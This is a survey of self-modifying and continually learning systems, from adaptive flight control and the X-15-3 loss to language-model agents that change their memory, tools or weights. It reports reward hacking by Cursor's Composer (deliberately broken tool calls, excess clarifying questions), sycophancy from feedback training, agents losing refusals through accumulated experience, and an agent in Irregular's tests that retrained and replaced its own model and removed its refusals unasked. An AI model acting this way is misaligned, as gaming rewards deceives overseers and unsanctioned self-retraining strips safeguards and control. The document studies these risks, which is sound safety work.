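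Fan and colleagues write that the model in use only got better over the eight sessions, but the gains didn't build on one another. Each session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the one before. If session 8 had come before session 2, accuracy would have fallen from 63.8% to 61.3%.

In another test, the researchers overwrote a small part of a copy of the model with random noise, which reduced the copy's accuracy from 58.5% to zero. The undamaged model examined the copy, found the damaged matrix and capped its extreme values, but also capped values in 19 healthy matrices. The copy's accuracy recovered to 33.0% with all these changes, and to 55.0% when the researchers applied only the change to the damaged matrix.

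Smaller models in the same family did far worse under the procedure without the outside check. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit. The 4-billion-parameter model broke itself in every test and withdrew its changes at the end. The 9-billion-parameter model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

The results come from one team and have not been peer reviewed. The Rio Times' automated newsroom, in *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), had found no independent replication by 26 November, ten days after the paper appeared. The article also describes an earlier experiment by Takehi and colleagues at MIT, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016% of a much smaller model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Editing weights without training may work in more than one setting, but in the MIT experiment a stronger model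 did the editing.

### Do the improvements last?

Changes to an agent's memory, skills, tools or weights can all survive a restart. It is harder to show that the agent keeps improving, building on earlier lessons without losing old abilities.

RAX comes closest to showing gains that build on one another, because its wheeled robot combined skills from several sessions into a longer job. The demonstration was small, though, with one robot and a few skills. MetaClaw improved steadily at tasks with recurring conventions, but its advantage disappeared in the longer and harder test. SEAL lost some of its earlier learning as it added more, and the self-edited Qwen model has shown only separate gains, each from the same starting point. So far, systems that change weights have mostly shown short-run gains.

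How much a skill library helps may depend on how well the model maintains it. In *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex built a fairly compact library and used its skills often in later tasks. The older GPT-4o accumulated more skills but used them less, so its growing library was a poor sign of learning. It apparently used them less because it kept writing narrow skills for individual tasks when it could have combined them.

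Developers replace agents' base models, sometimes several times a year. When they do, any lesson stored in an adapter or a direct edit to the weights has to be learned again. The new model can still use a written rule, such as one about backups, although it may interpret the rule differently.

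## Instability in controllers that adjust themselves

Most of the language-model agents described above change between jobs, but a robot's controller may change many times a second while keeping the robot upright. The controller learns from the robot's motion and also causes much of it, so each adjustment alters the data used for the next one. A series of small adjustments can eventually make the robot shake violently, even if each was reasonable given the data at the time.

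Engineers have studied this problem since the 1950s as part of adaptive control. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the field to autopilots for fast aircraft. Flight conditions varied so much that fixed settings would have confined these aircraft to a small part of their operating range. An early method from 1958, the MIT rule, adjusted each setting in the direction that would reduce the current error. It could make the aircraft unstable, especially when there was a lag between measuring the error and changing the setting. Researchers then turned to Lyapunov's method, which proves stability by finding a quantity, similar to energy, that can never increase, though the proof applies only to the machine as the equations describe it.

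### A gain that keeps rising

The simplest example has one error, x, and one adjustable setting, the gain k, which determines how strongly the controller corrects the error:

x′ = u

u = −kx

k′ = 0.1x²

The prime means rate of change per second, and u is the controller's command. In the last two lines, the controller uses the measured value of x. The rule for k makes sense because a large error suggests the correction is too weak. With a perfect sensor and no delay, the rule works well. If x starts at 3 and k at 2, the error shrinks towards zero and the gain k settles at about 2.2.

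Suppose that sensor noise keeps the mean square of the measured error at 0.5. Positive and negative noise don't cancel out, because the rule squares them, so the gain k rises by 0.05 a second and never stops. This would be harmless in the ideal machine, which is stable for any positive gain. But if each correction takes effect 0.1 seconds late, the loop is stable only while k is below π/(2 × 0.1), or about 15.7. At that limit, an oscillation with a period of 0.4 seconds sustains itself because every correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late. Starting from 2, the gain reaches the limit after about 274 seconds.

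Nothing outside the controller has changed in that time, and a four-minute test would have ended before the failure. Once the oscillation has a mean square of 50, the gain rises by 5 per second, which makes the oscillation grow faster. A real loop would probably fail a little earlier than 274 seconds, because the error starts to grow as the gain approaches the limit.

### Drift, bursts and Rohrs's counterexamples

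This slow movement, called parameter drift, can also affect controllers whose settings move in both directions. When a machine repeats the same motion for hours, many combinations of settings may control it equally well, so the data don't determine which is right. Noise then moves the settings from one combination to another until they reach one that makes the loop unstable.

The resulting oscillation gives the controller a lot of information about the machine, so it may quickly relearn good settings and the motion may become calm again. Drift then resumes, and the next burst of oscillation may come hours later. Long calm periods therefore don't show that the settings are far from the limit. The scalar example can't recover like this because its gain never falls.

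In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) showed that the standard methods of the time could fail in this way despite their stability proofs. They considered disturbances that the controller can't measure and fast dynamics that the designer's model leaves out, such as the 0.1-second delay in the example. In a 1983 version of the paper, Rohrs and colleagues identified two places in the adaptive loop where a limited input can produce an unlimited response. A commanded motion that oscillates at the wrong frequency can alone drive the gain up until the neglected dynamics make the loop unstable.

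The journal's editor noted that the paper had "spurred much discussion" for years and printed a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström after it. The proofs were correct for the machines they assumed, but every real machine has some delay, flexibility or friction that its model omits.

### Four remedies and their costs

A dead zone stops adaptation while the error is small enough to be noise. In the example, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.71, so the designers might switch off learning whenever the measured error is below 2.1. The controller then can't learn to correct smaller errors. If the noise follows a bell curve, it will still occasionally exceed 2.1 and raise the gain, so the loop would fail after about 2.4 hours instead of 274 seconds. A dead zone prevents drift completely only if the noise never exceeds a known limit.

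Parameter limits, also called projection, keep a setting within a chosen range. Capping the gain at 10 would keep the example stable indefinitely, but the designers can choose a safe cap only because they know that instability begins at 15.7. If wear doubled the delay to 0.2 seconds, instability would begin at 7.9 and the cap would be too high. A lower cap would be safer, but might prevent the controller from coping with a heavy load. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, use projection to prove robustness to neglected dynamics for linear machines whose full state the controller can measure.

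With leakage, the setting is constantly pulled back towards a trusted value:

k′ = 0.1x² − 0.01(k − 2)

With leakage, the same noise raises the gain only to 7, where the pull back towards 2 balances the effect of the noise. But leakage also makes the controller forget. If the machine needs a higher gain for a heavier load, the gain drifts back towards 2 whenever the errors are small, and the controller has to learn the higher gain again. Leakage also works only up to a certain noise level. If the mean square of the noise tripled to 1.5, the gain would rise towards 17 and the loop would become unstable.

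The last remedy is to vary the machine's motion enough for the data to determine every setting, which engineers call persistent excitation. This uses energy, causes wear and disturbs the task. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe the trade-off using Alexander Feldbaum's 1960 idea of dual control, in which every action has to balance probing to improve the controller's knowledge with caution to keep the machine stable. The variation also has to be at frequencies where the model is accurate, since Rohrs and colleagues showed that variation at the wrong frequency can cause instability. Persistent excitation would make the scalar example worse, because the extra motion increases x² and the rule can only raise the gain.

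### The loss of the X-15-3

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew to the edge of space. Its tail surfaces controlled it well in dense air but had almost no effect at the top of its flight, which made it hard to choose a fixed gain. The third aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive control system called the MH-96. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the system raised its gain until the controls began to oscillate at the verge of instability, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size.

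This meant the designers didn't need accurate data on the aircraft's aerodynamics. Over 65 flights, the system kept the aircraft's response nearly constant in almost all conditions where the tail surfaces worked. But in those flights, pilot commands and stray signals sometimes lowered the gain at bad moments, and the gain sometimes exceeded the critical value, which made the aircraft's motions grow.

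On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the X-15-3 to 266,000 feet. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight to the second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after release, the motor of a wingtip experiment began to arc, which disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. NASA (2015) attributes the arcing to a high-voltage part in a commercial motor. The experiment had flown at lower altitudes without trouble, and the designers had assumed it would be safe higher up.

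The aircraft's nose drifted slowly to the right. Adams had switched his main attitude instrument to a rarely used mode, and he probably read it later as if it were in its normal mode. The flight controllers on the ground had no display of the aircraft's heading, and they told him he was in "real good shape" 36 seconds before he reported a spin.

The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns, upside down and diving at more than four times the speed of sound. Adams still had a good chance of pulling out and landing, according to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 entered a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation that drove the tail surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees a second. A surface moving at its maximum rate lags behind its commands, like the delayed correction in the scalar example. The aircraft began to break up after another 17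 seconds, and Adams was killed.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the electrical arcing started the accident, so the adaptive system probably didn't. They also conclude that the aircraft would very likely have been saved if the ground controllers had ended the mission when they saw clear signs of malfunction. But they attribute the break-up itself to the forces from the MH-96's oscillation. Adams could probably have prevented it by switching the system off when he took manual control, as the procedure required. Barshi and colleagues also fault the design for letting a failure in the adaptive system interfere with the pilot's control.

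Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. NASA (2015) explains that the oscillation seemed harmless on its own but became destructive when combined with other failures.

*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2008) describes a simulation of the X-15 and the MH-96 that represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the flight and entered a spin, and the adaptive gain went into a limit cycle. However, the simulation didn't reproduce the excessive rocking of the wings or the recovery from the spin.

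Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller. It calculates how much of the error comes from control surfaces reaching their limits and ignores that part when it learns, because no change of settings could correct it. The new controller completed the simulated flight safely. Dydek and colleagues go much further, claiming that with such a controller all 200 or so X-15 flights would have been safe "without a single exception".

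Their evidence doesn't support such a broad claim. They assumed the 80% loss, and the new controller's equations already allowed for control surfaces losing effectiveness. Those equations may not have accounted for arcing that corrupted several systems at once while the pilot misread his instruments.

### A more limited adaptive system

NASA later used adaptive control on its Space Launch System rocket, but gave it much less freedom. VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023), in *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, describe a system that adjusts a single number, k, which multiplies the commands of an ordinary controller. Without its limits and with a simpler filter, the adjustment rule is:

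k′/c = Kₑyₑ − Kₛyₛ − (k − 1)

The first term raises k when the rocket responds too slowly compared with a reference model. The second lowers k when the commands oscillate rapidly, an idea the designers took from the X-15 and a related spaceplane. The last term, leakage, pulls k towards 1, which restores the ordinary controller. The constants K set the strength of the first two terms, and c sets the overall speed of adaptation. In early versions, k had to stay between 0.5 and 2.

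The MH-96 kept raising its gain until the controls began to oscillate, which VanZwieten and colleagues' design rules forbid. NASA tested the newer system on more than 100 simulated launches flown by an F/A-18 jet, then used it on the uncrewed Artemis I launch in November 2022, where it performed as intended. But that launch stayed within expected conditions, so it provided little evidence about the emergencies the system is meant to handle.

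### Switching between stable modules

An agent can also become unstable when each of its modules is stable. Suppose that a robot has a soft gait and a stiff one. If it is leaning sideways by x, each gait brings it back like a damped spring:

x″ = −0.2x′ − sx

Here s is the stiffness, which is 1 for the soft gait and 10 for the stiff one. With either gait alone, the sway shrinks by about 10% a second.

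Now suppose the robot leans 1 cm to the left and uses the stiff gait, which pulls it back quickly. It is moving at about 3 cm a second when it passes upright. If it switches to the soft gait at that moment, the weaker spring takes longer to stop it, and it sways 2.6 cm to the right. If it then switches back to the stiff gait, the cycle repeats on a larger scale. Each swing takes about two seconds and multiplies the sway by 2.6, so after ten seconds the equations give a sway of more than a metre. A recogniser that confuses two floors could produce this timing by accident, especially if the swaying affects its readings.

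A minimum dwell time prevents this by making the robot keep each gait for a set period after switching. In this example, a switch to the stiff gait and back can multiply the sway by at most about 3.2. Two six-second stays reduce the sway to 30% of its size, so a full cycle multiplies it by at most about 0.96 (3.2 × 0.30). A six-second minimum therefore ensures that the sway dies away, whenever the switches occur.

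If a robot must keep each gait for at least six seconds, it could walk on oil with the wrong gait for too long. Designers could allow occasional quick switches if the robot then keeps the next gait for longer, so that the average stay is long enough. They could also give both gaits the same stiffness and vary only the damping, which would make any sequence of switches stable but the gaits less specialised.

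If the modules keep learning, a dwell time that used to be safe may become too short. For instance, halving the damping in both gaits would double the dwell time needed. In *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky prove a related result for aircraft controllers whose settings vary with flight conditions, showing that the motion stays within bounds if the commands change slowly enough.

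### What applies to neural controllers

A neural controller that adapts while it works has the same feedback loop. In *Adaptive-MHE* (2026), the study of the legged robot that pushed a basket, the robot's estimate of the basket's mass determines how hard it pushes, and the basket's response determines the next estimate. This case is fairly close to classical adaptive control because the unknowns are physical quantities. Designers can rule out a negative mass, and they can stop updating the estimate when the basket isn't moving enough to reveal its mass.

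The four-legged robot in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) also adjusted to its load as it walked. Both studies mainly show adaptation within a task, but the scalar example failed only after appearing to work normally for more than four minutes. Researchers would have to run the robot for hours under constant conditions to find slow drift, and record its internal estimates as well as its falls.

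Deliberately varied motion can work on real machines. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021) describes test flights of Learn-to-Fly, a system that used programmed test movements to help model a remotely piloted aircraft in flight and updated the controls to match. In one flight, the researchers deliberately made the aircraft less stable in roll. The aircraft rocked from side to side at first, which would have been more dangerous near the ground, then settled as the system's model became more accurate.

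RMA, the walking system from 2021, trained on the effects of its own poor estimates and updates its estimates less often than it sends motor commands. Both features reduce the risk of the feedback loop in which a bad estimate leads to a worse one, but neither guarantees stability.

The mathematical guarantees are much harder to transfer. They typically assume that the designers know the form of the machine's equations and lack only some of the numbers, and that some setting of the controller would work. A network that learns to walk from camera images has no such equations. Its weights don't correspond to physical quantities, and many sets of weights can produce the same gait.

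Parameter limits are less useful in a neural network because capping every weight doesn't have the clear effect that capping a single gain at 10 does. A layer that connects 256 units to 256 others can amplify a signal by a factor of 25.6 even if no weight exceeds 0.1. Two such layers can amplify it by a factor of about 655, unless the functions between them limit the signal. Much lower caps would prevent this, but might leave the network unable to control walking.

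Leakage transfers more easily. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare such changes in the adjustment rule with regularisation in machine learning, which includes pulling a network's weights towards zero. Pulling weights towards zero also helped in Dohare and colleagues' tests of networks that gradually stopped learning. For a deployed robot, a pull towards the last tested weights would be safer, because the robot couldn't walk if all its network's weights were zero.

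Designers can also copy the rocket's approach and limit how much the learner can change the robot's behaviour. For example, they could freeze a tested policy and let a second network adjust each motor command by up to 10%. They could then test the robot with the largest adjustments in many combinations, without having to understand the second network's weights. These tests would not prove that the robot is stable, because adjustments of 10% at the wrong moments can still build up a sway, as the two gaits did. The robot also could not learn anything that needs a larger change, such as walking with a broken leg.

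## Unsafe behaviour learned from ordinary use

A language-model agent can learn harmful behaviour from ordinary use, without being attacked. Its users' feedback may reward the wrong thing, or its experience of completing harmless tasks may make it less likely to refuse a harmful one. Its performance figures can improve at the same time, so the problem can be harder to notice than an unstable controller, which usually makes a machine shake.

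### Cursor's five-hour training loop

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains some of its models on the behaviour of the people using them. One of these models, Tab, suggests edits while a programmer types. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. A suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, and showing nothing earns zero. If the user's chance of accepting is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

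0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training on this reward teaches the model to show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new version of Tab made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions in total as before but had fewer unwanted ones to dismiss.

In March 2026, Cursor reported that it was training Composer, its coding agent, in a similar way. Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code while a user oversees the work. It is fairly easy to simulate a computer for such an agent to practise on, but much harder to simulate the user. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a training loop that uses real sessions instead.

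At the start of each cycle, software in the editor records how users respond to the current version. Cursor turns billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from these sessions into rewards and uses them to adjust the model's weights. It then tests the new version for significant regressions. If the results are good, Cursor releases it to users, and their responses provide the rewards for the next cycle. Each cycle takes about five hours. Cursor keeps it short because the training works best on data from the version it is updating.

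In an A/B test, Cursor gave different users different versions of Composer 1.5. With the improved version, the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users or a margin of error. An edit can stay in the code because it is good or because nobody has checked it, so the first measure is ambiguous.

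### Two ways Composer avoided bad scores

Live training also led to reward hacking, which means scoring well on the feedback signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure.

Composer works by calling tools, such as a command that opens a file. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer learned to make a deliberately broken call on tasks where it was likely to fail, so that it would never receive a negative reward. Suppose that success scored 1 and failure scored −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a genuine attempt would average −0.6, while a broken call would carry no penalty. Training would make genuine attempts less likely, and unpenalised broken calls could take their place. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

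The other, less obvious hack involved the part of the reward that depended on Composer's edits. Because Composer wasn't penalised for code it didn't write, it began to respond to risky tasks with clarifying questions. A question is often the right response to an unclear request, but the reward never penalised Composer for asking too many. Without a correction, Composer would have made far fewer edits, but Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

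### Would users notice the cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because the model can exploit any step between collecting the data and calculating the reward. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack in effect alerts developers to a flaw.

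The argument works for behaviour that users notice, dislike and react to in a way that Cursor measures. The questions hack supports it only partly, because any one user would have seen only a reasonable question, and Cursor found the problem in its own figures for edits.

Users also can't react to harm they don't see. Suppose Composer writes a login page that works but has a security hole. The user keeps the code and doesn't complain, so the edit looks like a success. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour, but the hole might go unnoticed for months. If the page then leaks customers' data, the people harmed aren't the ones who gave feedback.

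In other cases, users see the behaviour and like it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, even when they were angry or about to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new version had done well on the standard tests, and an A/B test had suggested that users liked it. OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off.

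This case is only partly reassuring for Cursor. Public complaints exposed the problem within days, but the feedback system had counted the change as an improvement. The flattery was extreme and arrived all at once. If a system updated itself every five hours and became slightly more flattering each time, users might never notice a change large enough to complain about.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, found a similar effect in a controlled experiment. They simulated users with biased preferences and trained models on the conversations those users preferred. The models consistently became less honest, although nobody had meant to train them to deceive. Real users are less consistent than simulated ones, so the effect in practice could be weaker.

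### Changing the users instead of the work

A learner can also score better by changing the people who judge it. In Jain's simplified example, the average reward for a suggestion is p − 0.25, where p is the probability that the user accepts it. If p rises from 30% to 50%, the average reward rises fivefold, from 0.05 to 0.25. The increase is the same whether the suggestions improved or users became used to accepting them without reading them.

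*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines changes in a learner's inputs that are caused by its own outputs. For example, a news recommender is supposed to predict what its readers will like. It could do this by learning their tastes, or by showing them articles that make their tastes narrower and easier to predict.

Rewarding only immediate results may not prevent this. Suppose an action lowers the learner's reward by 1 point now but makes the next user worth 3 points more. A learner that counts only the current reward has no reason to take the action, even though the action gains 2 points overall. However, Krueger and colleagues found that the incentive can return if another process selects between learners. In their tests, they periodically copied the learners with the best recent scores and discarded the worst. Learners that had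 given up immediate reward could then do well in the selection because they benefited from the changes they had caused. Moving learners between groups of users reduced the problem, because a learner no longer inherited the users it had influenced.

Cursor's results don't suggest that Composer has changed its users in this way, and collecting feedback within an hour limits how much the training can reward long-term effects. However, repeatedly comparing versions and keeping the better one is also a selection process. If the same people use one version throughout a long A/B test, a version that makes them less careful could win. Often reassigning users to different versions would help with this problem, but not with habits that every version encourages. The incentive to change users could also grow as agents take on longer jobs. Jackson and colleagues expect users to eventually check in only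 every few hours or less often, and they are adapting the training to judge complete outcomes.

### Less caution without harmful training

Feedback can reward the wrong behaviour, but an agent may also become less safe while learning to do exactly what its developers want. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call the harmful, unintended results of an agent's self-improvement "misevolution". They tested agents that changed their own weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps an agent uses to produce an answer).

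The table gives the main results for memory and workflow, including the effect of adding a short safety instruction. The first four rows cover coding agents asked to write harmful programs. The last row covers a separate test of agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | After, with safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
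| Memory | Harmful requests fulfilled | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests fulfilled | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |
| Memory of misleading ratings | Unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

In the first memory test, an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds fixing real software bugs and summarising the strategies that worked. Its weights did not change. With the summaries in its context window, it refused barely half of the harmful requests. In about a quarter of cases it neither refused nor succeeded, so refusals fell by more than working harmful code rose.

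The workflow test began with an agent that wrote one answer to each programming problem. An automatic search for a workflow that solved more problems then produced one in which the agent wrote three answers and combined them or chose between them. The selection step tended to pick more detailed answers, and when the request was for malicious software, the most detailed answer was often the most dangerous. In one case, the agent passed over a mock-up that only printed messages and chose a program that could communicate with an attacker's server.

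In the last row of the table, the memory contained records of past actions and their ratings. Agents copied whatever had earned high ratings, even when it was wrong for the new case. One medical agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had records suggesting that reassurance worked well, and it told a person who had been shot to take deep breaths. This example shows how badly an agent can misuse its experience, but Shao and colleagues wrote the records by hand, so the 71.8% isn't an estimate of how often such mistakes would develop naturally.

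In another experiment, a customer-service agent built up its own memory over 100 simulated conversations. Its behaviour stayed about as safe as before until the test at round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. The logs showed that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings. Each test had only ten questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But a change like this would be hard to catch with a monthly check, because it can follow from a single conversation.

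### Reusing unsafe tools and training on self-made problems

An agent can also save programs that contain mistakes and reuse them as tools. Shao and colleagues gave agents an ordinary task, such as writing a program to unpack an archive, then a similar task in which security mattered. An archive can contain a file name that makes a program write outside the intended folder unless the program checks for it. If the agent's first program lacked this check, reusing it could damage other files.

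Across eight models and 25 pairs of tasks, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. Shao and colleagues' introduction gives a figure of over 76%, but their detailed results show that this was the rate for the worst model, GPT-4o. Some tools were unsafe from the start, while others were sound but the agent used them without the necessary checks. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

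These figures may overstate the effect of reusing tools. An agent that wrote a new program for each task might make the same security mistakes, and the 65.5% figure doesn't separate those mistakes from ones made worse by storing tools. Storing a tool does let one mistake affect many later tasks, though, and a tool that has worked several times may seem more trustworthy than it is.

Safety declined more gradually when models changed their weights. Shao and colleagues tested Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model invents coding problems and trains itself by solving them. They checked two models every ten steps over 200 steps of training. Both models' responses to harmful requests became less safe as training went on, with some fluctuation. One was a base model, which had not had the later training that usually teaches a model to refuse, so the result is weaker evidence about models with extensive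 safety training. An agent that learned to operate a computer also became less safe. After its self-training, it followed harmful instructions and clicked on fake websites designed to steal information, although it had previously refused the instructions and avoided the websites.

Shao and colleagues also gave one self-trained model extra safety training. Its rate of safe responses rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before self-training.

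### Why harmless experience makes agents less safe

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) looked more closely at agents that change only their memory. The agents practised on harmless web or household tasks, and the researchers then gave them harmful ones. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks in which the agent behaved unsafely, before and after it gained a memory of past work. The first two columns are web tests and the last is a simulated home.

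| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |

The researchers tested seven models, and the unsafe rate rose in all 21 comparisons. Some of the increases are small enough that each could be due to chance, but chance alone is unlikely to explain an increase in every comparison.

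In a longer test, Qwen3-32B kept adding to its memory for more than 800 steps. Its unsafe rate on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to over 55%, or roughly 20 more of the 657 test cases. The increase is modest and comes from one model and one benchmark, but it is worrying because the rate never returned to its starting level. In the shorter tests, the unsafe rate rose quickly at first and then levelled off, so agents do not necessarily keep getting less safe at a constant rate.

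Zhao and colleagues think the main cause is that the stored experience is almost entirely about how to finish tasks. One of their examples is a household agent with three sensible pieces of advice in its memory: focus on the objects the task needs, find an object before using it, and don't worry if a plan includes unnecessary steps. The agent is then told to pour water on an alarm clock and turn it on. Its memory has advice on how to carry out the instruction but none on whether to do so.

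The content of the stored experience affects safety much more than its length. GPT-4o's unsafe rate on BrowserART was 37% without experience and 51% with it. To test whether longer prompts explained the increase, the researchers replaced the experience with extra standing instructions of the same length, and the rate was 38%. Retrieving more items also made behaviour less safe, although each item was harmless.

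The researchers also examined cases in which adding experience turned a safe response unsafe, and sorted them by main cause. In some, the experience described an action that is dangerous in certain settings, such as lighting a fire. In others, it described a general routine for getting things done. In a third group, the agent had previously failed to do the harmful task only because it formatted its plan incorrectly, and the experience taught it the correct format. This group made up 5% of GPT-4o's cases on BrowserART but 38.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's on SafeAgentBench.

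Cases in the third group are still dangerous because the agent ends up doing something harmful, but it may have been just as willing beforehand and less able. Benchmarks that count only completed harmful tasks can't distinguish a loss of caution from a gain in skill, and agents normally gain skill as they learn. A drop in the refusal rate, like the one from 99.4% to 54.4%, is clearer evidence that the agent has become less cautious.

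### The same problem in the weights

Training on harmless data can also make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained two models on ordinary questions and instructions. One of them, Qwen-2.5-7B, complied with 2.1% of harmful requests before training and 12.7% after training on 3,000 randomly chosen examples.

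Some examples did more damage than others. Before training, Bach and colleagues measured how strongly each example would pull on the model's weights:

Gᵢ = ‖∇L(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ₀)‖

Here L is the model's error on question xᵢ with target answer yᵢ, and θ₀ is the set of original weights. The gradient, ∇L, measures how the error changes with each weight, and the double bars denote its overall size. After training on the 3,000 examples with the largest gradients, Qwen-2.5-7B complied with 18.4% of harmful requests, compared with 5.8% after training on 3,000 examples close to the median gradient size.

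The examples with large gradients often had very short answers, such as a single label. The original model tended to write at length, so learning to be brief required a large change. Bach and colleagues suggest that large changes move the model back towards its state before safety training. That state still has a strong influence because the model learned from far more text before safety training than during it. In both models, training on examples with large gradients brought the outputs closer to those of the version without safety training, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

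Leaving out the examples with large gradients is a simple precaution because it requires no new safety data. But the examples that would change the weights most may also be the ones an agent in the field most needs to learn from. A company's unusual rule for handling refunds, for instance, might produce a large gradient because the agent would otherwise get it wrong, and filtering could keep the agent safer by preventing it from learning that rule.

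### What the remedies restored

The simplest remedy for unsafe behaviour learned through memory is to tell the agent to treat past experience as reference material and make its own decision. In tests by Shao and colleagues, this raised the refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering little more than a quarter of the loss. They suggest that safety training may be too shallow to survive continued learning, and that agents trust their own past experience too much. The instruction might help with this excessive trust, but it wouldn't fix shallow safety training.

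Liu and colleagues repeated some of these tests in early 2026 on 11 newer models. In the customer-service cases, ten of the models gave unsafe responses 90–100% of the time with a misleading memory and 0–10% of the time without it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any of the four settings. The safety instruction had mixed effects. It reduced GPT-5.2's unsafe rate in sales from 100% to zero but left its rate in customer service at 100%. Kimi-K2's rate in sales rose from 80% to 100%.

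In the retest's sales cases, the same ten models behaved unsafely 40–80% of the time without memory, so memory explains only part of their high scores. The retest also isn't independent confirmation, because it came from the same laboratory as the original study and shared several of its researchers and its 40-case design. Zhao and colleagues' study comes closer to independent confirmation, since a different group using different agents and tests also found that memory made behaviour less safe.

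An agent that resists one form of misevolution can still be vulnerable to others, so one good result isn't enough to show that it is safe. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted the misleading ratings completely, but it became less safe in all three of Zhao and colleagues' tests after harmless practice. Liu and colleagues also found that it reused tools unsafely in 40% of cases and that a safety reminder made no difference.

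Zhao and colleagues added 50 harmful tasks to the agent's practice and controlled whether it stored examples of refusing them, carrying them out or both. The agent became less safe when it stored only examples of carrying them out. Storing refusals largely prevented the decline in safety, even when the agent also stored harmful actions, but it then completed fewer harmless tasks. It seems to have learned to refuse in general, not which tasks to refuse. A business that measures its agents by completed tasks would have a reason to remove the stored refusals.

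### An agent that retrained its own model

In all these studies, the developers had decided in advance which part of the agent would change. An agent with enough access to its own software may change a different part. In September 2026, TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* reported on tests by Irregular, a company that studies AI security. Irregular had a coding agent maintain an application that used a language model to answer questions. Users had supposedly complained about wrong answers, and the agent had full access to the system so that it could fix the problem.

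The agent trained a new version of the language model and put it into service, although it could have changed the application's code instead. Nobody had told it to train or replace anything. The agent used the same language model as the application, so it had also replaced the model it ran on itself. The new model could reproduce some private details that Irregular had placed in the training data, even without access to the original records.

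In another test, Irregular trained the model to refuse questions about certain names, then told the agent that the application was refusing too often. The agent retrained the model, and the refusals stopped. The names belonged to fictional competitors, so no harm resulted, but the same kind of retraining could remove a refusal that protects people.

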